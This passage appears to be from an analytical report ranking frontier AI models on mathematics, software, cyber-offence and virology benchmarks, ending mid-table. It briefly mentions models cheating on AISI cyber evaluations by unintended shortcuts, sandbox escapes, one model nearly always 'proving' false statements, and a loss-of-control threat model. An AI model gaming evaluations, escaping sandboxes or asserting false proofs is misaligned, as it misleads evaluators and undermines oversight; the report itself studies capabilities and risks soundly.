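In May 2026, Epoch AI put Opus 4.6's Math-ECI within a point of its general ECI. This is compatible with the model's 47% on the Olympiad, because Epoch AI compared the model's math scores with the model's overall level, while the Olympiad compared it with its rivals.

The type of test matters too. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own benchmark of expert-level problems, checks a final answer, and a model can get full credit for a correct answer without a complete argument. A proof grader takes off marks for the missing steps. MathArena's results for the same models show how much the gaps vary:

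| Model | Olympiad proofs | Final-answer contests | Research questions with a final answer | Rejecting false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 92.3% | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 82.3% | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.8% | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 78.3% | 58.0% | 4.5% |

Proof writing was probably a separate weakness for Opus 4.6, which trailed GPT-5.4 by 48 points on proofs but only 4 on final-answer contests. Saturation could account for some of the difference, since the best models score close to 100% on the easier contests. But the gap was still only 9 points on the research questions, which MathArena draws from new papers and on which even the best models score well below 100%.

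The last column supports that reading. MathArena altered statements from recent papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passed if it reported that the statement was false or that it couldn't find a proof. Opus 4.6 passed 4.5% of the time, so it nearly always offered a "proof" of a false statement. A model that does this may also fill gaps in a real proof with unsupported claims, though MathArena didn't test the connection.

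Model rankings change even within mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 by 3.5 points on final-answer contests but lost to it by 21 points on proofs. The first gap may be within error, but the results show that the best model depends on the type of mathematics.

### June to September 2026: the lead in mathematics changes hands twice

Anthropic took the lead on FrontierMath in June. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, the hardest set, and GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. Epoch AI ran both with the same harness and maximum reasoning effort. Earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on Tier 4. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 83.0%, still behind Fable 5.

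A Claude model may have been first in both mathematics and software engineering that summer, which would mean the reversal had disappeared for a while. This is uncertain because the two leads come from different kinds of evidence. Nobody repeated the Olympiad's human-reviewed proof grading with Fable 5, and the software ranking depended on how testers scored the work.

The reversal returned in September with GPT-6 Astra. In the scores Lee reported, it set a record in mathematics but was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The software lead may be no larger than measurement error. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 a general ECI of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, an average of 1.4 points on each side. If two models had independent errors of that size, the error on their difference would be about 2 points. A 3-point lead would exceed that, but domain-specific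 indices use fewer benchmarks and usually have wider intervals.

Other coding results don't agree on Fable 5.1's lead. OpenAI published these scores when it launched Astra:

| Coding test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% | 44.5% | 52.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 67.4% | 69.9% | 73.7% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 63.6% | 64.9% | 63.6% |
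| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 50.9% | 53.5% | 53.4% |
| Internal database migration | 63.9% | 57.8% | 50.3% | – |

Astra beat Fable 5.1 on all five, although the older Fable 5 narrowly beat Astra on both versions of FrontierCode. OpenAI chose which tests to publish, and on FrontierCode it gave Astra extra instructions about writing clean code that a project could accept, so the table probably makes Astra look better than it is. But Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, also ranked Astra first on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

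Epoch AI's index is the better evidence here because it pools benchmarks that no single developer selected. Claude models have also been relatively strong in software for several generations. Even so, the case that Astra led in mathematics is stronger than the case that Fable 5.1 led in software engineering.

### What a saturated FrontierMath does to the comparison

The mathematics lead also has a measurement problem. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scores 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, while Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both score 87.8%. These percentages match 40 and 36 correct answers out of 41, so the ten-point lead is probably a difference of four problems.

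Suppose Astra solved every problem that Fable 5.1 solved, plus four more. If the two models were equally able, each problem that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either. The chance that the same model would solve all four is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. Tier 4 alone is therefore fairly weak evidence that Astra is better at mathematics.

Near 100%, a single problem also has a large effect on the capability a score implies. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the ECI curve puts a model with 40 of 41 answers correct about 37 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and a model with 39 correct about 30 points above it. A perfect score, clipped to 99.9%, would put a model 69 points above it. The test can show that Astra is very good at these problems, but not how much better it is than Fable 5.1.

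This is one reason to prefer the Math-ECI, which combines several tests. It requires at least two benchmarks that the model has not saturated. Astra's Tier 4 score is too high to count, so its Math-ECI must draw on at least two other mathematics tests.

According to its *AI in math*, Epoch AI also announced a harder benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, on 1 September. It contains 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. The problems are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, so the benchmark could test proof writing without human graders or a jury of AI models.

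### Why time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable

METR's time horizons have a ceiling too. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person 8 hours or more, and METR has timed people on five of those. No task is longer than 30 hours. When a model completes most of the long tasks, there are few failures to show where its success rate starts to fall.

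In that situation, the fitted curve depends heavily on other parts of the data. METR showed this with Opus 4.6 by changing all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The altered results were strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the occasional failures on very easy tasks made the curve steeper, which moved its 50% point towards shorter tasks.

Errors in the recorded human times also affect the horizon estimates. METR estimates that 80% of timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose lengths METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One correction for this cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

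Most of these problems affect the leading model more than the others, because it is closest to the limit of what the suite can measure. They make the size of Opus 4.6's lead doubtful and time horizons even less useful for ranking later models. In May, METR had no time horizon for either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

### Do longer coding tests give the same order?

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR, contains much longer tasks. A model has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read its documentation and see some example tests. To pass, its version must produce exactly the same output on every test, including some the model never sees. According to Epoch AI, each model on the leaderboard attempts 15 programs in two programming languages, three times each, with up to seven days per attempt.

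One of the programs is gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that rebuilding it would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI calls near-perfect but doesn't count as solved. Even two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours, far above the level at which METR considers its time horizons reliable. But the model has an exact specification in MirrorCode tasks, because it can check its work against the original program. Models may be able to do much longer tasks when the goal is that clear.

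Mantell and Stewart reported a best score of 56% at MirrorCode's launch in June. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), which listed three models, attributes that score to Opus 4.7. This fits the earlier pattern of Claude leading on long software tasks, but three models are too few to compare with the order on other benchmarks. Clark (2026) quotes the MirrorCode paper as finding that both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, for $100 to $400. The original programs are open source, so the models may have seen them in training, and Epoch AI can't rule out that memorization helped.

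On another coding benchmark, the order depends on the scoring rule. Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench has one score for code that works and another, the "tasteful" solve rate, that also judges its design. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives both for July:

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
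| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 led by ten points when code only had to work, but came last of the four models when design was scored too. Someone who needs maintainable software would presumably prefer the ranking that includes design. For hazards, the score for working code may matter more, since code for an attack or an unauthorised experiment only has to work. MirrorCode also leaves design out of its scoring, yet a Claude model led there, so whether design is scored can't be the only reason that software rankings disagree.

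Snorkel AI (2026) reported that by the end of July, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had tied at 33 tasteful solves each. Together they solved 55 different tasks. All three solved only 13 of these, so 18 tasks had exactly two solvers and 24 had only one. Some of this difference is luck, because a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail on the next, but a tie on a software benchmark clearly doesn't mean that the models can do the same work.

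### The newest models

Newer models have changed the overall order, but how they compare by domain remains unsettled. Claude Fable 5.2's record general ECI in November was five points above the October scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These scores aren't quite comparable, because Epoch AI changed its fitting method in between. General scores also can't show whether the order of models reverses between mathematics and software engineering.

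Some evidence on software comes from GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) described Gemini 4 Neon as an impressive improvement but still overrated, and Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it "bad at software engineering", so OpenAI's relative weakness in software may have lasted into November. However, GDPx averages only about 19 tasks per field, and one task can move a field's score by around five points. Because it has no mathematics section, it can confirm only the software half of the reversal.

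Leading an index also doesn't mean a model can do a job. Hong reports that Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

### What each skill indicates about hazard

The ability to complete long software tasks is closely related to two of the hazards that worry developers and governments. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, so a model that can do this for days without help could speed up the development of its successors. The same ability makes loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, more dangerous, because a model acting against its operators' wishes would need to keep a complicated plan going and recover from its own mistakes. METR gives priority to time-horizon measurements that will be used to assess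 these kinds of risks.

Direct tests of AI research would be better still. Vals AI, an independent tester, runs one called the RSI Index (for recursive self-improvement), which has five tasks in autonomous AI research and development. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 came first with 35.0%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 32.1%, and led on four of the five tasks. This fits Claude's strength in software, but the result dates from 4 September, probably too early to include GPT-6 Astra.

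Time horizons may overstate how ready a model is for either hazard. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR has found that models do worse on messier ones. Taking over a company's computers or running a research programme would be very messy. Time horizons also measure only how much a model might be able to do, not whether it would try to escape control.

Mathematical ability leads to harm less directly, because a proof can rarely hurt anyone on its own. Cryptography is the clearest exception. Much of the encryption that protects banking and private messages is secure only because certain mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, take far too long to solve. A model that found a fast way to solve one of these problems could expose every system that depends on it. All of those systems would need a different kind of encryption, so fixing one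 program wouldn't be enough.

That would require new mathematics, so benchmarks of research and proof are more informative about this danger than contests with known answers. Models are already contributing at that level. OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from a previous bound of 240. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. The result about prime gaps doesn't break any encryption, and most research mathematics wouldn't either. A high rank in mathematics is therefore a reason to test a model on cryptography, but it is a poor substitute for that test.

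## Cyber capability: the order depends on the task and the month

Cyber capability is a group of skills, and a model can be much better at one than at another. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes between two skills that an attacker needs, finding a weakness in software (vulnerability discovery) and using a known weakness to make the software do something unauthorised (exploit development).

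Testers also distinguish isolated challenges from whole attacks. A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained security exercise in which the solver must find a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a whole chain of attack steps, so it also has to plan and recover from mistakes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that when a model stalls on a range, it can be hard to tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

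These skills don't improve together. The security firm Irregular tested two OpenAI models in partnership with the company, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real software and hardware, with no planted weakness | 15% | 38% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Isolated tasks: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
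| Isolated tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra more than doubled Sol's success rate on real systems and multi-stage scenarios but did only slightly better at evasion. Sol was already close to the maximum on the network tasks, so Astra had little room to improve there. Both models failed about half the time at evasion, so lack of room doesn't explain the small difference on those tasks.

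### GPT-5.5 against Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software through Project Glasswing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. AISI tested both models on the same challenges and cyber range, so this is one of the better-controlled cyber comparisons between rival model families.

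The challenges came from a suite of 95 CTFs at four levels of difficulty. AISI describes the top level, "expert", as work for someone with at least ten years' experience in cybersecurity. On the harder levels, each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of expert attempts and Mythos Preview on 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. Both scored well above GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%).

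All four percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would be 21 expert tasks with five attempts each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times.

Earlier in April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had put Mythos Preview's expert score at 73%. The Decoder gives the lower figure without explaining the change. A score of 73% would be 77 successes in 105 attempts, five more than 72. AISI makes five attempts at each task, so a change to a single task or its grading could account for the whole difference. So could ordinary variation, if AISI repeated the runs. AISI does adjust the suite, which had grown to 96 tasks by July.

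Mythos Preview ranks ahead of GPT-5.5 if its score is 73%, but behind if it is 68.6%. The lower figure is better here because it comes from the same comparison as GPT-5.5's score. Either way, the two models were about equal on isolated expert tasks.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were also about equal on AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of around 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. Both averaged about 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the earlier models. A later AISI post reports 3 completed runs for GPT-5.5, so the two models may have tied.

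Neither model completed a smaller range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Both got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the industrial equipment, so their failures are weak evidence of how well they could attack the equipment itself.

### A newer checkpoint changed the result

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at a particular point in its training. After its April report, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which did much better on both ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the new results:

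| Model | Expert CTFs | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 68.6%, first given as 73% | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview therefore had quite different results under the same name. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate, but the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower.

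A modest improvement in reliability can greatly increase how often a model completes a range. Suppose a model has the same chance q of completing each step, and one failure ends the run. Its chance of completing all 32 steps is q³², which is 32% when q is 96.5% and 62% when q is 98.5%. Two extra percentage points of reliability per step would therefore nearly double the number of completed runs. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can retry them, but the calculation suggests why two models that look equal on isolated tasks might perform differently on a range.

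AISI's 80% time horizons for cyber tasks, measured with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, didn't show which of the two models was more capable. Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. That leaves too few failures to estimate a horizon reliably. METR has the same problem with its software tasks.

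GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the longest tasks but failed more than a quarter of its attempts at the expert tasks. Many of those failures must have been on tasks that experts finish in under eight hours, so how long a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model.

Token limits can also affect the order. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget, so a low limit may hide part of their lead over older ones. In July, AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the flag by an unintended shortcut may get a score that overstates its hacking skill.

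### Why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked equal

In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an early version of the Cyber-ECI and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The overlap between these intervals doesn't establish a tie, since both depend on the same trend line. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploit development.

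Many people had thought the two models were equal, partly because some of the first published comparisons used an early checkpoint. Epoch AI scored that checkpoint separately and found it very close to GPT-5.5, so these people were often right about the version they had seen tested. Project Glasswing's participants received the stronger April version.

Saturation also hid the difference, because Mythos Preview had nearly reached the maximum on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level CTFs, and on CyberGym, in which models try to crash software by exploiting known vulnerabilities, 1,507 in total. The practical maximum on CyberGym is below 100% because about 5% of its descriptions are too vague to identify the right vulnerability.

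Two newer benchmarks still had room at the top:

- ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It gives partial credit for up to 16 levels of control over the software, the highest of which is running code of the attacker's choice.
- ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. A model passes only if it manages to run its own code. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is possible for 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the maximum score.

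Both contributed heavily to Mythos Preview's lead on the Cyber-ECI, as did AISI's ranges and an Anthropic benchmark of blockchain-based financial contracts. The index left out the newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps. Including it would probably have widened the lead.

The index has some weaknesses as a comparison of rival model families. Most of its benchmarks measure exploit development, and only one is explicitly about defence. The scores for three others come from OpenAI's own model cards. They help rank GPT models against each other but probably add little to a comparison with Claude.

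### Why the lead in finding vulnerabilities is less clear

Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark that tested how well models discover vulnerabilities in source code, so it looked at public vulnerability records after Mythos Preview's release. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and an older model might also have found many of these vulnerabilities if organisations had spent as much on the search.

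Reports from individual organisations are mixed. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of vulnerability. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked networking tool, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier AI tools, but those tools had already searched the code, so there may have been little left for any model to find.

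The security start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. This is some evidence against a large jump in the ability to find vulnerabilities. The evidence is weaker if the small models only had to examine the relevant code, since finding a vulnerability in a large program also means working out where to look.

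Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which vulnerabilities were serious. Its skill at exploit development probably helped, because a working exploit proves that a suspected weakness is real. These improvements could save security teams a lot of time even if the model found no more vulnerabilities than its predecessors would have on the same budget.

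### GPT-6 Astra takes the lead in exploit development

By September, the best models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 but has looser cyber and biology safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted users. OpenAI published these scores when it launched Astra:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
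|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100.0% | 78.5% | – | – | 70% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 30.4% | 28.4% | 22.0% |
| SRE-Bench (analysing software without its source code) | 88.0% | 55.9% | – | – | 12.5% |

ExploitGym gives the best comparison because it includes Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Astra led Mythos 5.1 by 12 points. With 898 problems, chance differences in which problems were included would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 or 5 points. OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for its own models but reports that they are fast enough for this to make little difference. If only 65% of the vulnerabilities can be exploited, Astra exploited about two-thirds of those and Mythos 5.1 a little under half.

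Opus 5 is the only Anthropic model in the other two rows, so Astra's lead over Claude probably looks larger than it was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the card's cyber evaluations, including ExploitBench.

ExploitBench was saturated after only about three months. Astra's perfect score also raised the possibility that it had seen some of the vulnerabilities in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, or 11.5% when Sol ran into fewer of the test's limits. The gap suggests that memorisation doesn't explain Astra's improvement. OpenAI gave no Claude scores on the new version, so these results can't confirm how the two companies' models rank against each other.

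Astra also led on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. It scored 59%, compared with 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview, 27% for Sol and 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI in June that results from different developers were comparable, but Astra's result came later.

Mythos 5 scored about 10 points higher than Sol on CyScenarioBench and 2 points lower on ExploitGym. The ExploitGym gap is within error and CyScenarioBench has only ten scenarios, so these results don't establish that the models' order reverses between cyber tasks.

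Astra's lead over Anthropic may have lasted only a few weeks. Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had tied Astra on the Cyber-ECI by late October. A newer analysis, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses the index to measure the gap between closed models and those anyone can download.

### Zero Energy has not ranked the rival families

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network of AISI's hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but this one had none and followed many recommended security practices. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

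| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also reports that the models built and repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges.

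The test was easier in some ways than a real attack on a well-defended company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra access. The lack of a security team matters especially because Irregular found so little improvement in evasion. A model that can break into an unwatched network might still set off alarms if defenders were monitoring it.

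AISI published no Zero Energy results for Claude or Gemini models, so the range ranks three OpenAI models but doesn't compare OpenAI with Anthropic or Google. AISI expects to test other developers' models in the future. ExploitGym measures only one of the skills the range requires, so Mythos 5.1's score there, which was nearly the same as Sol's, is weak evidence that it would also have failed the range. Anthropic has since replaced Mythos 5.1.

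Even when AISI tests the others, success rates on Zero Energy may not distinguish the best ones. Both Astra models already have perfect records, so another model could match them but not beat them. The time and cost of each run would still be informative. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra's.

The newest Claude model has two versions with different safeguards, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding vulnerabilities than earlier Claude models, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). That doesn't show whether it is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Where Gemini models rank is even less certain, because OpenAI's launch table has no cyber scores for them and AISI hasn't published a separate cyber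 evaluation of any Gemini model.

### Does cyber rank follow software or mathematics?

In early 2026, models ranked in the same order on AISI's cyber range, The Last Ones, as on long software tasks. Opus 4.6 got further through the range than GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 had twice its score on the Mathematical Olympiad. Opus 4.6 also had the longest time horizon that METR had measured by March. Both kinds of task require a model to keep working through a plan for many hours, so it makes sense that the same model did well on both.

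In September, the ranking in exploit development matched the one in mathematics instead. Astra beat Mythos 5.1 on ExploitGym and led the Math-ECI. But in software engineering, Lee put Astra three points behind Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1. That gap may be within error, so this is only weak evidence that different models led in cyber and software.

Cyber rank therefore doesn't consistently follow either one. Overall capability may be a better guide. When Astra led on ExploitGym, it was also ahead of Fable 5.1 on the general ECI, and in October it was tied with Opus 5.5 on both the general index and the Cyber-ECI. Two comparisons are too few to establish a rule, but they fit AISI's explanation for the recent gains. According to The Decoder, AISI sees cyber skill as largely a by-product of improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

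Developers can also train a model specifically for cyber work, which would weaken the connection. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities and confirm that they are real. A specialised model could be the best at these tasks without leading in software engineering, mathematics or overall capability.

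## Virology and biology: knowledge tests, laboratory agents and refusals

Frontier models are harder to rank in biology than in mathematics or software because they often refuse to answer the questions. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered, so the ranking depends partly on how testers score refusals. It also depends on which biology skill is tested. In 2026, OpenAI's models have led on tests of laboratory knowledge, while Claude models have usually done better than OpenAI's at interpreting experimental data.

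### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can help a virologist whose experiment has gone wrong. It has 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. The test covers standard methods, including some that people could misuse, but leaves out material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

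Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get credit for 53% of six-statement questions. At 92%, it would get credit for 61%. A small difference in knowledge can therefore produce a fairly large gap in scores, and a score near 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's advice is wrong.

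Epoch AI notes that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, even with internet access. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. The official answers represent the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio thinks models did well because they identify that consensus better than most individual experts do. In a few cases, models consistently disagreed with the official answer, so a perfect score may not be the best possible performance.

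Claude may have led on VCT for a while at the end of 2025. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* page lists Claude Opus 4.5 first with 48%, followed by o3 with 44% and Claude Opus 4.1 with 43%. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are missing from its top scores, and either might have scored higher.

### OpenAI's lead on knowledge tests

SecureBio tests every model with identical configurations, so its results are better for ranking than scores from different developers. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT, the highest of any model SecureBio had tested. It was the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert who took the test. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached about 54% without OpenAI's Codex harness, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

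SecureBio has three other knowledge tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers common laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work on a few viruses that experts consider especially dangerous if misused. World-Class Bio has 96 open questions about things that only a handful of specialists know. OpenAI published SecureBio's best scores for Sol on all four tests:

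| Test | GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | 60.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 68.4% |
| World-Class Bio | 53.2% | 68.3% |

OpenAI's lead is clearest on World-Class Bio. The pre-release GPT-5.5 beat every model from other developers and trailed only GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4. Sol's improvement on this test is smaller than the table suggests, because SecureBio later scored GPT-5.5 at 59.7%, six points higher than the score in the table. That difference is larger than Sol's gain on any of the other three tests.

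OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, made little further progress in virology. In OpenAI's own VCT runs, Sol scored 55.5% and Astra 55.8%, a difference of about one question. OpenAI lists 350 questions for Sol and 322 for Astra, so the two runs may have differed slightly. On ProtocolQA, which asks models to find errors in published laboratory protocols, the score fell from Sol's 43.5% to Astra's 41.4%. Both scores are below OpenAI's expert threshold of 54%.

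Over the same generation, OpenAI's score on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym rose from 30% to 42%. A large improvement in one hazard domain can come with almost none in another. Refusals may explain some of the difference, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused notably more than earlier models on some biology tests. But SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) found mixed changes in the newest model and no distinct jump in its biological capabilities.

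SecureBio also combines its results into a public Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the ECI. Because the index is a single number, it doesn't show whether a model knows a lot of virology or is good at analysing data. Different developers seem to lead on those two skills.

### Claude's lead over OpenAI in interpreting data

*BioSecBench-Function* (Wang, Xu and colleagues) tests how well AI agents work out what a virus, bacterium or toxin does from experimental data. In each of the 111 evaluations, the agent receives files from a published study, such as assay results or a protein structure, and must draw a specific conclusion from them. A program grades the answer. The agent has no internet access, so it can't look up the study.

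Researchers at the company LatchBio ran eleven models in 22 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each evaluation, for a total of 7,326 runs. Their main measure is the endpoint pass rate, the share of correct answers after leaving out refusals. Claude Opus 5 came first with 50.3% when it used Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. The top three combinations all used Anthropic models, and the bottom six all used OpenAI models.

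Claude's lead depends heavily on the harness. Opus 5 scored 50.3% with Claude Code, 45.4% with Mini-SWE-Agent and 43.0% with Pi. It refused about 17% of attempts with both Claude Code and Pi, so refusals don't explain the gap between those two scores. A developer's own harness isn't always the best for its model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38% with Pi but 32% with OpenAI's Codex.

All eleven models ran with Pi, so those results allow a comparison that holds the harness fixed. These are the scores for seven of them:

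| Model, with the Pi harness | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 43% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42% | 40% |
| Grok 4.6 | 42% | 42% |
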